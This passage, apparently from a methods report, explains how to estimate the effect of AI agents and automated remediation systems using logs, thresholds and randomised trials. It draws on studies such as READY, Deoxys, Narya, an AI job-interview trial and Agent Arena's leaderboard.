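The company can also randomise only a small share of its work. According to *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026), Netflix serves a small fraction of its traffic with a randomised rule and records the exact probability of each choice at the time. Similarly, the company could randomise 10% of its incidents and route the rest as it thinks best, but it would wait longer for a precise result.

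If nobody recorded the probabilities, analysts can try to estimate them by fitting a model to the logs. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) did this for the choices made by a health coach built on a tool-using language model. Any error in the estimates carries over to the weights, and the pilot had only 23 sessions.

Reconstruction can't help where the old rule involved no randomness. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) finds that existing methods that rely on randomness are severely biased when applied to logs from such rules. An alternative is to train a model to predict the missing outcomes, as *Beyond IPS* (2026) does for advertising systems. But the paper's error bound includes a term for ads that a new rule would show but the old data don't cover, and more logged data doesn't reduce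 that term. The company would face the same problem with complex incidents that the agent had never handled.

### Cases on either side of a threshold

A fixed threshold can provide a comparison even without randomisation. Suppose the agent handles every incident for which its confidence is at least 80%, and engineers handle the rest. An incident at 80.5% is probably about as hard as one at 79.5%, yet the agent handles one and engineers handle the other. A regression discontinuity design uses this sudden change. If S is the score and *k* the threshold, the effect at the threshold is

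lim(s↓k) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s↑k) E[Y | S = s],

the success rate as the score approaches *k* from above minus the success rate as it approaches from below. In practice, analysts fit a line on each side, using only cases within some distance of the threshold, called the bandwidth. They then measure the gap between the two lines at *k*.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) used this design at Stanford Hospital. Every 15 minutes, software combined 31 clinical measures into a score from 0 to 100 for each patient's risk of deteriorating. When the score reached 65, the software alerted the patient's nurse and doctor, who were supposed to meet and go through a checklist. People chose every action, so the software wasn't an agent, but the same design works for any treatment that starts at a threshold.

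Of 9,938 patients, 963 had a highest score within 7 points of the threshold. The outcome was whether a patient needed the rapid response team, moved to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest. For patients at the threshold, the alert reduced this risk by an estimated 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). A slightly narrower bandwidth, chosen by an automatic procedure, gave a reduction of 11.9 percentage points, but at bandwidths above 9 score points the interval included zero. The evidence therefore favours a benefit, but its size remains quite uncertain.

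The design fails if people can manipulate the score. Engineers who trust the agent might rerun its diagnosis until the confidence reaches 80%, mostly for incidents they expect to go well. Cases just above the threshold would then differ from those just below. Gallo and colleagues tested for an unusual cluster of patients on one side of the threshold and found none. Patients' age and other illnesses didn't change abruptly there either. They also checked patients from before the alerts began, for whom a gap at the threshold of 65 would have been a warning sign, and found a statistically insignificant difference of 2.7 points (−3.7 to 9.1).

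Even a clean result applies only to cases near the threshold. Gallo and colleagues can't tell whether the alert helps a patient with a score of 90. Similarly, the company would learn how the agent does on incidents it is barely confident enough to handle. That would help the company decide whether to lower the threshold from 80% to 78%, but it would be a mistake to judge the agent's overall performance by those incidents.

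Overrides complicate the calculation because crossing the threshold then only makes it more likely that the agent handles an incident. *Can routine assessment of older people's mental health lead to improved outcomes* distinguishes this fuzzy design from a sharp one, in which the threshold fully determines who gets the treatment. Suppose the agent handles 10% of incidents just below the threshold and 70% just above, and the success rate is 3 points lower just above. Dividing −3 points by 0.6, the increase in the agent's share, gives an effect of −5 points. This effect applies to incidents near the threshold whose handler depended on which side they fell.

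Some routing rules combine so many inputs that the boundary between cases the agent handles and cases it doesn't is hard to find. *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) offers a method for these rules that replaces the boundary with each case's approximate probability of being sent to the agent.

### What READY measured about confidence

Routing cases by confidence only makes sense if the agent is more confident when it is right. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 16 agent systems with 750 clinical auditing cases. In one kind of case, the agent read a patient's records to determine whether acute kidney injury had developed within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gave one of four verdicts, two of which meant that the evidence was inconclusive, and stated its confidence as a percentage.

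The paper's framework, READY, uses this confidence to decide which verdicts to accept automatically and which to send to a human reviewer. Such an arrangement is often called selective autonomy. If *c*(t) is the share of verdicts accepted at threshold *t*, *a*(t) is the share of those that are correct, and *h* is the reviewers' success rate, the reliability of the whole system is

R(t) = c(t) × a(t) + [1 − c(t)] × h.

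For each system, Chatrath and colleagues used half of the cases to find the threshold that required the least human review while reaching the target reliability plus a margin of 5 points. They then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the other 375 cases. A system passed only if the lower end of its confidence bound reached the target. Across a range of targets, 95% of the chosen thresholds passed with the margin, but only 46% passed without it.

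At a target of 76%, 15 of the 16 systems passed. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on their own (72.8% and 72.5%), but GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence was more informative. A randomly chosen correct verdict from Sonnet 5 had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for guessing. Across all 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well confidence separated right from wrong verdicts.

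Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five distinct confidence values. No threshold reached the target while letting it keep any cases, so it passed by sending every case to a reviewer. Scores this coarse would also rule out a regression discontinuity, because hardly any distinct scores would be close enough to the threshold to compare.

Chatrath and colleagues could try many thresholds on the same saved runs because the agent finished its work before anyone decided whether to review it. The company could also reuse saved runs while its agent only recommends actions. Once the agent restarts services, a reviewer can't take over the incident as it was before the restart, so the company would need new runs for each rule.

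READY's results don't show that adding the agent improves on having people do all the work. The study assumed a 90% success rate for reviewers instead of measuring it. Sonnet 5's system had an estimated reliability of 85.6%, and 26.6 of those points came from multiplying its 29.6% review rate by the assumed 90%. If clinicians working alone also got 90% of all cases right, adding the agent would lower reliability by 4.4 points. The agent might still be worthwhile, because clinicians would review fewer than a third of the cases.

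The combined system could do better or worse than clinicians working without the agent. Reviewers get the cases that the agent was unsure about, which may be harder than average for people too. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers' success may depend on the routing rule. When they lowered reviewers' assumed success rate from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53.0% to 76.3% across all targets and systems. To compare the combined system with clinicians alone, somebody would have to give clinicians a comparable group of cases without the agent.

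### Logs without randomisation

Often a company starts asking about an agent's effect after months of unrandomised use. It can then adjust for recorded differences between the agent's cases and everyone else's. For recorded facts *x*, the adjusted effect is

Σ_x P(x) × { E[Y | agent, x] − E[Y | engineers, x] }.

The company calculated the −5.8 points this way, with the class of incident as *x*. Dozens of recorded facts have too many combinations to tabulate, so analysts use regression or machine learning instead.

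Adjustment requires overlap, which means the agent and the engineers must each have handled some incidents of every kind in the comparison. Where there is no overlap, a statistical model may still produce a number by extending a pattern from other incidents. The company can drop the kinds of incident that only one side handled, but it must then say that its result doesn't cover them.

It also requires a record of every important cause that affected both the choice of handler and the outcome. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how unstable the results can be when that record may be incomplete. The study covered 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents and compared those that credited a co-author, usually a human, with those the agent wrote alone. Maintainers merged 53.8% of the co-authored requests and 79.8% of the others, so human involvement appeared to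 make a merge less likely.

Most of that gap came from Codex, which made 65% of the requests, had a high merge rate and rarely credited a co-author. The result reversed for Copilot and Devin when each was analyzed separately, with co-authored requests merged more often by 41.2 and 33.5 points. When Yu and colleagues compared requests within the same project, Devin's advantage fell to 1.6 points and Copilot's to 36.2. Adjusting for the number of commits (separately saved changes) reduced Copilot's advantage to 24.4 points. Among requests with more than one commit, Copilot's advantage was 4.8 points and no longer distinguishable from zero. But only 38 of those requests were Copilot's work alone, so the test could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 22 points.

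It's unclear whether the analysis should adjust for commits. More than half of the requests that Copilot wrote alone were unfinished drafts, and most had a single commit, so the adjustment removes an unfair comparison. But a person may improve the agent's work by adding commits, and then the adjustment also removes part of that benefit. The company can avoid this problem by adjusting only for facts known when an incident opened. For instance, it shouldn't adjust for how many steps the agent took, because that is partly a result of giving the incident to the agent.

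Even the smallest of these differences could reflect selection. Yu and colleagues point out that developers may put effort only into requests they already consider promising, and conclude that establishing causation would require a randomised experiment.

A sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to change the conclusion. In a simple version, the bias equals the cause's effect on success multiplied by the difference in how often it occurs in the agent's cases and the engineers' cases. Suppose some incidents involve an undocumented component that lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points, whoever handles them. To account for the agent's entire 5.8-point deficit, such incidents would have to be 29 percentage points more common among the agent's cases than among engineers' cases of the same class. That seems unlikely if engineers tend to keep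 unusual incidents for themselves.

Suppose the adjusted result had been 5 points in the agent's favour. The same component would erase that advantage if it were 25 points more common among the engineers' cases, which is much easier to believe. For comparison, engineers would have resolved 88.8% of the agent's mix of incidents and resolved 62.0% of their own, so the recorded difference in difficulty alone created a bias of 26.8 points. An unrecorded cause with a fifth of that influence would erase a 5-point gain.

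### Deoxys: a policy from logs and a test in production

An older system from Microsoft shows how much a company can learn from logs before it needs an experiment. *DEOXYS* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes software that responds when a machine in Microsoft's cloud stops communicating. It chooses between rebooting the machine and redeploying, which moves its virtual machines to healthy hardware. Deoxys makes much the same choice as the invented company's agent, though it isn't built on a language model.

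Zhang and colleagues trained it on 20,218 failures from one month, all handled by an older policy of hand-written rules. They used double machine learning. One model predicts downtime Y from the diagnostic signals X, and another predicts the chosen action A from the same signals, with 0 for a reboot and 1 for a redeployment. Subtracting the predictions leaves the part of each that the signals don't explain, and a further model estimates how one depends on the other:

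Y − Ŷ = θ(X) × (A − Â) + error.

Suppose the models predict from a machine's signals that downtime will be 10 minutes and that the chance of redeployment is 30%, but the old policy redeployed and downtime was 8 minutes. Counting redeployment as 1, the action was 0.7 above its prediction and downtime was 2 minutes below. Over thousands of failures, these pairs of differences show whether redeployment shortens or lengthens downtime for machines with given signals. The procedure trains the prediction models on one part of the data and applies them to another, so that memorised cases don't distort the result.

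Double machine learning can handle many signals and complicated relationships, but it still requires overlap and a record of whatever influenced both the action and the outcome. The signals only partly described the state of a failed machine. Zhang and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the result because the old policy chose its action from the signals, so anything hidden could affect the choice only through them. This reasoning is good when an automatic rule makes the choice and the log contains all its inputs, but it would fail for engineers, who also act on what they notice elsewhere. Overlap requires that the old policy sometimes treated similar machines differently, and the paper describes its choices as partly random.

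Microsoft then tested Deoxys against the old policy in 23 regions of its cloud between February and June 2023. Each machine had an equal chance of being assigned to either policy, and it kept that policy throughout because a bad choice after one failure can cause the next. Average downtime was 53% lower with Deoxys, and the rate of interruptions to virtual machines was 49.5% lower. The selection of easy cases can't explain these figures, because they come from the randomised test rather than the logs. Median downtime was 49% lower, which suggests that the improvement didn't depend on a few extreme failures.

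The test included 802 failures under Deoxys and 845 under the old policy, but Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the precision of the 53% figure is unclear. Average downtime per failure is also a slightly awkward measure, because a policy can change how many further failures occur and so which ones are averaged. The result covers only the 55% of requests where the diagnosis was uncertain and the machine hadn't recovered by itself in time. The test compared two automatic policies and didn't include a group of machines for which engineers made the choice.

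The test also included a small group of machines that always redeployed. Deoxys had 24% less downtime than this group, which had 106 failures. Combined with Deoxys's 53% reduction relative to the old policy, this implies that always redeploying would have cut downtime by about 38% (1 − 0.47/0.76), though it would have needed more spare machines. A fixed rule that doesn't use the diagnostic signals would therefore have achieved much of the improvement.

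## Randomly assigning cases, machines or people to the agent

The random draw is the simplest part of a test like the one Microsoft ran on Deoxys. The company also has to decide which incidents are eligible, whether to assign incidents, services or engineers, when to start and stop counting, and what to do when an engineer takes over an incident assigned to the agent.

Microsoft had to settle all of this in a running cloud for its older system Narya, whose evaluation was the only one to reach grade E4 in the survey by Zhao and colleagues. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya's first 15 months in production, starting in June 2019. Narya only picks from a short list of prepared actions, but a company testing an agent faces most of the same choices Microsoft did.

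### Eligibility, unit and assignment

Narya monitors the physical machines that host customers' virtual machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. It uses 51 hand-written rules and a trained model to predict which machines are about to fail. Customers' virtual machines are still running at that point, so there is time to move them. About a fifth of the warnings are false alarms.

Before Narya, Azure treated every flagged machine the same way. It stopped placing new virtual machines on it, tried to move the existing ones while they ran, waited seven days, forced out any that were left and sent the machine for repair. Because every machine got the same plan, the engineers couldn't tell what another plan would have achieved. They also tended to change the plan when a customer complained, without testing whether the change reduced interruptions overall.

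Each Narya experiment covers one kind of warning, such as a disk controller error. A machine becomes eligible when the warning appears, before Narya chooses an action. The possible actions include moving the virtual machines elsewhere, reloading the host's operating system while preserving them, and doing nothing, which provides the baseline and may also be the best choice because so many warnings are false alarms.

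Narya could try actions at random because the flagged machines were still working. Zhang and colleagues trained Deoxys on logs instead, because they thought random actions were too risky for machines that had already stopped responding. A random choice could apply the wrong remedy to many of them.

The unit in a Narya experiment is a request to deal with one flagged machine, but the same machine can be flagged again a week later for the same failing disk. If Narya moved its virtual machines the first time and did nothing the second time, the two groups would contain related cases. So each machine keeps the same action for the whole experiment. Narya puts the machine's ID and the experiment's name through a hash function, which turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. If there are four actions and the number is between 0 and 1, a number below 0.25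 means the first action, 0.25 to 0.5 means the second, and so on. Because the experiment's name is included, a machine can get a different action in the next experiment.

The invented company could also randomly assign whole services to the agent or to engineers. Suppose the agent restarts the checkout service on Monday but leaves a memory leak in place, which causes another incident on Wednesday. If the company assigns each incident separately, Wednesday's may go to an engineer, whose record would then include an incident caused by the leak the agent left. Assigning by service keeps both incidents with the agent, but it results in fewer independent assignments. A company with 60 services makes only 60, so its analysis can't treat 1,000 incidents as if each had been assigned independently.

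Fixed assignment also lets engineers learn which services' incidents go to the agent. An engineer who knows the agent will get the next checkout incident might declare that incident ineligible, so software should determine eligibility from the alert.

When an agent advises people, it is often best to randomize by person. An engineer who works with the agent all morning may learn from it and diagnose incidents better without it in the afternoon. If each engineer has the agent for every incident or for none, that learning stays out of the comparison group, as long as colleagues don't pass it on.

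### When the clock starts and stops

Some of Narya's actions take effect immediately and others take hours to begin. During those hours, a virtual machine may restart for unrelated reasons. If counting began at the action, these restarts would count against the fast actions but be left out for the slow ones. Levy and colleagues therefore start counting at the decision, which happens at the same point in every group.

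The company faces the same problem if its agent first acts 2 minutes after an incident alert and its engineers first act after 15. Counting an hour from the first action would give the engineers 75 minutes from the alert and the agent only 62. Counting an hour from the alert gives both 60 minutes.

Slow actions also need a longer observation window. Levy and colleagues watch the host for around 10 days after an action that blocks new virtual machines for seven days. Another action steers new virtual machines away from the host for 15 days and then returns it to normal use. It needs a 30-day window because the host may fail after its return. For a fair comparison, every group in the experiment needs the same window, because hosts watched for longer have more time to fail.

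Narya's outcome measure counts interruptions on the flagged machine and on any machines that receive its virtual machines. If it counted only the first, moving virtual machines from one faulty machine to another would appear to reduce interruptions. The measure captures this form of spillover, but not the loss of spare capacity when Narya blocks a machine. Levy and colleagues handled that separately by limiting how many machines Narya could block at once.

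### When the agent doesn't act

When several rules flag the same machine and call for different actions, Narya follows a fixed order of priority, so a machine assigned to a mild action may end up with a drastic one. Levy and colleagues keep these machines in their assigned groups because a machine that triggers two warnings is probably in worse condition than one that triggers only one. Removing such machines from the mild group but leaving similar ones in the drastic group would make the mild action look better than it is.

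Engineers who take over incidents from an agent create the same problem. Suppose the company randomly assigns 1,000 incidents to the agent and 1,000 to engineers. The agent acts in 600 of its incidents, and engineers take over the 400 that look difficult:

| Incidents | Assigned to the agent | Assigned to engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts, or would have acted | 450 of 600 (75%) | 420 of 600 (70%) |
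| Engineers take over, or would have | 160 of 400 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| All | 610 of 1,000 (61%) | 580 of 1,000 (58%) |

The company can see only the total of 580 in the right-hand column. It can't see the first two figures, because nobody knows which incidents engineers would have taken from the agent.

Comparing the totals gives the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being assigned to the agent, whether or not the agent acted. Here it is +3 points. If the company drops the 400 overridden incidents, it compares 75% with 58% and finds +17 points. If it counts them on the engineers' side, engineers have 740 successes in 1,400 incidents, or 53%, and the agent appears 22 points ahead. Both mistakes bring confounding back into a randomised test, because the agent is then judged only on the easier incidents.

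The company can still find the effect where the agent acted. All of the 3-point gain came from the 60% of incidents in which it did something, so the effect there is 3/0.6 = 5 points, which matches the first row of the table. If engineers in the comparison group sometimes use the agent too, the divisor is the difference between the two groups' rates of use:

effect where assignment changed who acted = intention-to-treat effect / (p_agent − p_engineers).

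If use is 60% in one group and 10% in the other, a 3-point gain would imply an effect of 6 points, which is the gain divided by the difference in use (0.5). The same division is used at a fuzzy threshold, and again the result applies only to incidents whose handling depended on the assignment. It doesn't measure how the agent would have done on the 400 incidents that engineers took away from it.

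The division is valid only if assignment affects the outcome solely through the agent's action. Suppose the agent investigates for ten minutes before an engineer takes over, and the delay lowers success on those 400 incidents from 40% to 37%. The agent's group then has 598 successes, the intention-to-treat effect falls to 1.8 points, and dividing by 0.6 gives 3 points instead of the true 5. If the agent's diagnosis instead helped the engineers who took over, the division would overstate the effect. The intention-to-treat effect is still correct in both cases, because it includes everything that follows from assignment.

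The 3-point figure is usually the better guide for a company deciding whether to keep sending incidents to the agent under the present arrangements. The 5-point figure is more relevant to whether engineers are intervening too often, but the company would still need to test what happens when they intervene less.

Overrides also make a test much less sensitive. With 1,000 incidents in each group, the margin of error is about 4.3 points on the 3-point effect and, after division, about 7 points on the 5-point effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point effect, the company would need about 4,200 incidents per group. If the agent acted in every incident and the effect were 5 points across all of them, the company would need about 1,500 per group.

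Assigning an action doesn't guarantee that it happens, as one of Narya's experiments shows. Levy and colleagues assigned some machines with disk controller errors to a soft reboot, which reloads the host's operating system and preserves its virtual machines. Offline tests had looked promising, but the reboot failed on all 51 machines where Narya attempted it, because they didn't meet its preconditions. The assigned group had slightly more interruptions per machine than the comparison group. An analysis restricted to successful soft reboots would have had no cases, while comparing the groups as assigned correctly showed that choosing this action didn't help.

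### How Levy and colleagues arrived at 26%

Levy and colleagues compare actions by testing whether the average number of interruptions per machine differs between groups. They use Welch's t-test, which allows one group to vary more than another. When one action is significantly better, Narya applies it to every machine with that warning and keeps monitoring. The experiments that reached a significant result took between 12 and 140 days, with a median of 29.5. Two others never reached one, and three were still running. Stopping at the first significant result makes it more likely that an action is wrongly judged better, unless the test accounts for repeated checks. The t-test also assumes roughly normal data, but a single machine once produced 106 interruptions in a cascade of failures.

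The main result is that Narya reduced interruptions by an average of 26% across nine experiments. This figure is an estimate for March 2020, 26.2% before rounding. Levy and colleagues compared interruptions under each tested action with interruptions under the original plan, then projected the original plan's rate onto the whole fleet to estimate what would have happened without Narya. The estimated difference was 26.2% of interruptions from the hardware failures that Narya targets, not of all interruptions across Azure.

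An experiment on a storage-cache error shows how the projection works. The old plan ended by sending the machine for repair, and the new one returned it to service. While Narya assigned each plan to half of the machines, Levy and colleagues estimated a saving of 25.2%. After Azure adopted the new plan everywhere, the saving roughly doubled to 50.3%, as one would expect, since only half the machines had benefited during the test.

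Levy and colleagues estimate that Azure would have saved 35.4% if it had known the best of the tested actions from the beginning. Part of the 9.2-point gap arose because some machines had to receive the worse actions during the experiment. The estimates have no confidence intervals, and most monthly savings lay between 20% and 40%. Because the groups were random, a real benefit is quite likely, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure.

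### Thompson sampling and what it does to inference

With fixed groups, half of the machines keep getting the worse action until the test ends. Levy and colleagues therefore moved some experiments to Thompson sampling, which assigns more machines to whichever action looks better so far. It is one of a family of methods called bandits, named after slot machines, where a gambler must choose between trying new ones and playing the best one found so far.

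Narya describes its uncertainty about each action's cost by a gamma distribution, a curve over positive numbers:

cost of action *a* ~ Gamma(1 + Σ c_i σ^(T − T_i), 1 + Σ σ^(T − T_i)).

The sums run over past machines that received the action. c_i is the number of interruptions for machine *i*, T_i is when Narya observed it, T is the present, and σ is 0.99, so older observations gradually lose weight. The first number is therefore a count of interruptions, the second is a count of machines, and the curve is centred roughly on the number of interruptions per machine. For each new machine, Narya draws one value from each action's curve and chooses the action with the lowest draw. If 20 recent machines had 16 interruptions in total under one action and another 20 had 24 under a second, the first action would get about 89% of the next machines, ignoring the loss of weight over time.

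Levy and colleagues estimate that using Thompson sampling in place of fixed groups would have reduced interruptions in the ongoing experiments by 14.4% over February and March 2020. They calculated this from the logs with inverse probability weighting.

The analysis becomes harder, though, because the groups' shares now change over time. Suppose two actions are equally good. In the first month, each gets 500 machines, and 40% of them suffer an interruption. The first action happens to do well early on, so in the second month it gets 900 machines and the other gets 100. A firmware update also lowers the interruption rate to 20% for all machines that month. Over both months, the first action has interruptions on 380 of 1,400 machines (27%) and the second on 220 of 600 (37%). The 10-point gap arises only because the first action got more machines when interruptions were rarer. Weighting by the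 recorded probabilities removes the gap and gives an estimate of 30% for each action.

Simple averages can be biased even if nothing changes over time. Suppose an action works half the time, and the company tries it on two incidents. If both fail, the company abandons the action; otherwise, it uses the action on thousands more. A quarter of the time, the recorded success rate stays at 0% because no more data is collected. The rest of the time, it ends up near 50%. The average recorded rate over many repetitions is therefore about 37.5%. Thompson sampling has a milder version of this problem because it tries an action less often after an unlucky start, which leaves less data to correct the estimate.

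Narya logs the probabilities needed for this weighting, and normally gives each action at least 5% of machines, or 10% when there are fewer than 100 warnings a day. Estimates for rarely chosen actions are still noisy. Ordinary confidence intervals may also be wrong, because later probabilities depend on earlier outcomes.

The minimum shares also protect customers. In simulations of the disk-controller experiment without Narya's safeguards, Thompson sampling settled on a single action in 27% of runs, and in 19% of those it was the worst action. Settling early is riskier when outcomes are slow to appear. Narya reduced interruptions by 8.5% on average when it waited for the full observation window before updating the probabilities, and by 7.1% when it counted only what happened on the day the action finished.

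Levy and colleagues consider fixed groups safer and point out that such groups allow more than one cost measure. Fixed shares are the better choice for a company that mainly wants to know whether its agent helps. If the company also wants to shift work toward the better option, it can keep a small share of incidents evenly split and shift the rest.

Azure has since replaced Narya with a broader system, which went into operation in 2024. In *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues report that it still uses fixed-group tests and bandits, and adds contextual bandits, which use the circumstances of each case to choose an action. They claim that the system reduced reboots by a further 36% or more, but they don't describe the comparison behind this figure, so it is much weaker evidence than the older 26%.

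### An AI that interviews job applicants

The same design works when the cases are job applications. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested an AI voice agent built on a language model at PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. The agent interviewed applicants by phone, following the same guide as the human recruiters, and told them at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and the applicant's scores on a standardised test, and made every hiring decision.

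The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. Of these, 67,056 were eligible and entered the draw: 40,103 went to the AI, 13,557 to human interviewers, and 13,396 to a group whose applicants could choose. The outcomes for the first two groups were:

| Share of all assigned applications | AI interviewer | Human interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 9.73% | 8.70% | +12% |
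| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% | +17% |

The published counts give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points for the increase in offers after AI interviews. Only 15% of the firm's recruiters had predicted an increase, while 36% had predicted a decrease.

These are intention-to-treat effects. The applicant refused to continue with an AI in about 5% of the AI interviews, and the system failed in 7%. Those applications stay in the AI group's total, so the results include the losses a firm would suffer in practice. Jabarian and Henkel had committed in advance to analysing every randomly assigned application.

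In the group that could choose between the AI and a human, 78% chose the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who chose a human. If the firm had let everybody choose instead of assigning people at random, and then compared offers, the AI would probably have looked worse than it was.

It's less clear whether the AI found better workers. More offers lead to more people in jobs even if the extra recruits are no better, so the 12% rise in offers could account for most of the 17% rise in retention. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to be employed a month later. But applicants accepted offers after the interview, so randomisation doesn't guarantee that these two groups are alike. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), a later version of the paper, adds that the productivity of hired workers didn't decline.

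The treatment also changed who evaluated the interview. Human interviewers evaluated their own interviews, whereas AI interviews were evaluated by a recruiter who hadn't taken part. Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted, and they gave those higher scores. Jabarian and Henkel attribute this to the AI drawing out more useful information, and it did cover more topics on average (6.8 compared with 5.5). Recruiters may also judge a recording more generously than a conversation they have just had. A group in which one recruiter reviewed another's interviews would help separate these explanations.

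Recruiters judged each applicant against a minimum standard, and the firm continually needed staff. If the number of jobs had been fixed, each extra offer in the AI group could have taken one away from the human group and exaggerated the difference between the groups.

The outcomes don't include the time recruiters spent reviewing interviews. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as human-led ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the firm after the study ended. He said in an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* that the firm now uses random assignment when it deploys its own AI.

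### Administrators with set tasks

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) describes Microsoft's trial of an agent for managing access to company systems. The trial recruited 162 freelance administrators and randomly assigned 79 of them to receive the agent's suggestions. All of them did the same four tasks, such as finding missing security policies, in a simulated organisation. Those with the agent scored 48% higher and took 43% less time at equal accuracy.

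The set tasks had known answers or a fixed marking scheme, so Bono and colleagues could score every administrator the same way. But the administrators could only read the simulated system, so the trial measured the quality of their answers without carrying any of them out. With so few people, random assignment also left the groups somewhat unbalanced in experience. All five administrators with less than a year's experience got the agent, while 20 of the 28 with one to three years didn't. Bono and colleagues found that experience significantly affected only one accuracy score, which they adjusted.

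The time savings are harder to interpret. On the task of adding new users to existing policies, Bono and colleagues compared times only among administrators who answered correctly, 76% of those with the agent and 49% of those without. Those who succeeded without the agent may be more skilled on average than those who succeeded with it, so the comparison may understate the saving. It could also overstate the saving if administrators without the agent succeeded mainly by taking longer. Random assignment supports comparing everyone's time or everyone's accuracy, but not the times of only those who answered correctly, because the agent affected who answered correctly.

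## Randomising the agent's components and single decisions

Microsoft's trial compared administrators who had the agent with administrators who didn't. If the invented company ran such a trial and its agent did 5 points worse, the company wouldn't know whether to replace the model, rewrite the instructions or have an engineer check each restart. Reading the records of failed incidents helps only a little, because they may show that the agent restarted the wrong service at 14:10 but not what would have happened if someone had stopped it. To find out, the company has to randomise either the agent's components from one incident to the next or what happens at single steps.

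### Drawing a configuration for each session

Suppose the company has two models and two sets of instructions. For each incident, it flips one coin to choose the model and another to choose the instructions. After 4,000 incidents, 1,000 for each combination, the success rates are:

| | Short instructions | Long instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 66% | 58% | 62% |
| Model B | 54% | 62% | 58% |
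| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Model A is 4 points better than model B, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The comparison is fair because the second coin gave both models the same mix of instructions. All 4,000 incidents also count towards the comparison of instructions, so the company can run both experiments without needing more incidents.

On average, the length of the instructions seems to make no difference, but short instructions are 8 points better with model A and 8 points worse with model B. A component's effect can depend on the other components, so the company should compare the combinations before choosing one.

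Agent Arena is a public leaderboard built on this idea. Arena, a company that ranks AI models by how they perform for visitors to its website, launched it in June 2026. Visitors bring their own tasks, such as writing code or researching a topic. In the general method, an agent has K components and each session *i* gets a randomly drawn configuration T_i. The estimated effect of choosing option *t* for component *k* is

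τ̂(k→t) = [ Σ_{i: T_ik = t} w_i Y_i / Σ_{i: T_ik = t} w_i ] − [ Σ_i w_i Y_i / Σ_i w_i ].

The effect of *t* is the weighted average outcome of the sessions that used *t*, minus the weighted average outcome of all sessions. In the company's table, model A's effect would be 62 − 60 = +2 points and model B's would be −2. Because each effect is measured against the average configuration, a model's effect can rise merely because a bad model has joined the pool.

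The weights correct for unequal chances, by the same inverse probability weighting that the company used for its routing rules:

w_i = Π_k q_k(T_ik) / p_ik(T_ik).

Here p is the probability with which the session drew each option, and q is that option's share of the baseline mix, which usually weights all options equally. Multiplying across components is valid because Arena draws them independently. Independent draws can also produce every combination, including some a company may consider unsafe, such as its weakest model with its widest permissions. The company would have to exclude those combinations from both the draw and the baseline, and use the probability of the whole configuration in the weights.

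At launch, Arena randomised only the main model, which chooses the tools to call, so K was 1. The leaderboard was therefore a large randomised comparison of models inside Arena's own harness, and it didn't yet separate the contributions of subagents, tools or instructions. In September, Arena tested 21 combinations of models and coding harnesses separately, and found that the choice of harness could change the cost significantly even when success rates were similar.

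### What the signals measure

The launch leaderboard averaged the effects on five outcomes, which Arena calls signals:

| Signal | What Arena counted |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on an approve or disapprove button for the task |
| Praise versus complaint | Whether the user's messages contained more explicit praise than complaint |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it |
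| Bash recovery | How many further commands the agent needed after a command-line error of its own |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that doesn't exist |

In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions, with about 2 million tool calls. If the sessions had been split equally among the 18 entries on the launch leaderboard, each would have had about 7,100, enough for a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points on a yes-or-no outcome recorded in every session. Scores on that leaderboard ranged from +10.7% for GPT 5.5 (High) to −25.1% for Grok 4.3. Each score averages different kinds of quantities, so +10.7% doesn't mean 10.7 more completed tasks in every 100.

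Two of the signals had a flaw that random assignment can't repair. Steerability counted only turns after a user's correction, and bash recovery counted only sessions with an error. The model influences which turns and sessions are counted, just as Microsoft's agent influenced which administrators answered correctly. Suppose one model makes 300 mistakes in 1,000 sessions and fixes 240, while another makes 100 in 1,000 sessions and fixes 60. The first scores 80% and the second 60%, although the second leaves users with fewer unfixed mistakes (40 instead of 60).

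Arena noticed this itself. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it extended steerability on 30 September to every turn it can judge, and on 12 October it changed the bash score to measure failures per command. Many models moved on the leaderboard as a result. Arena also began using a language model to judge each command, replacing simple rules that had flagged correct tests and empty searches as failures. On 18 November it announced another update, with new signal definitions and an Agent Arena Index. A change in a model's score across any of these dates may come from the change in definition alone.

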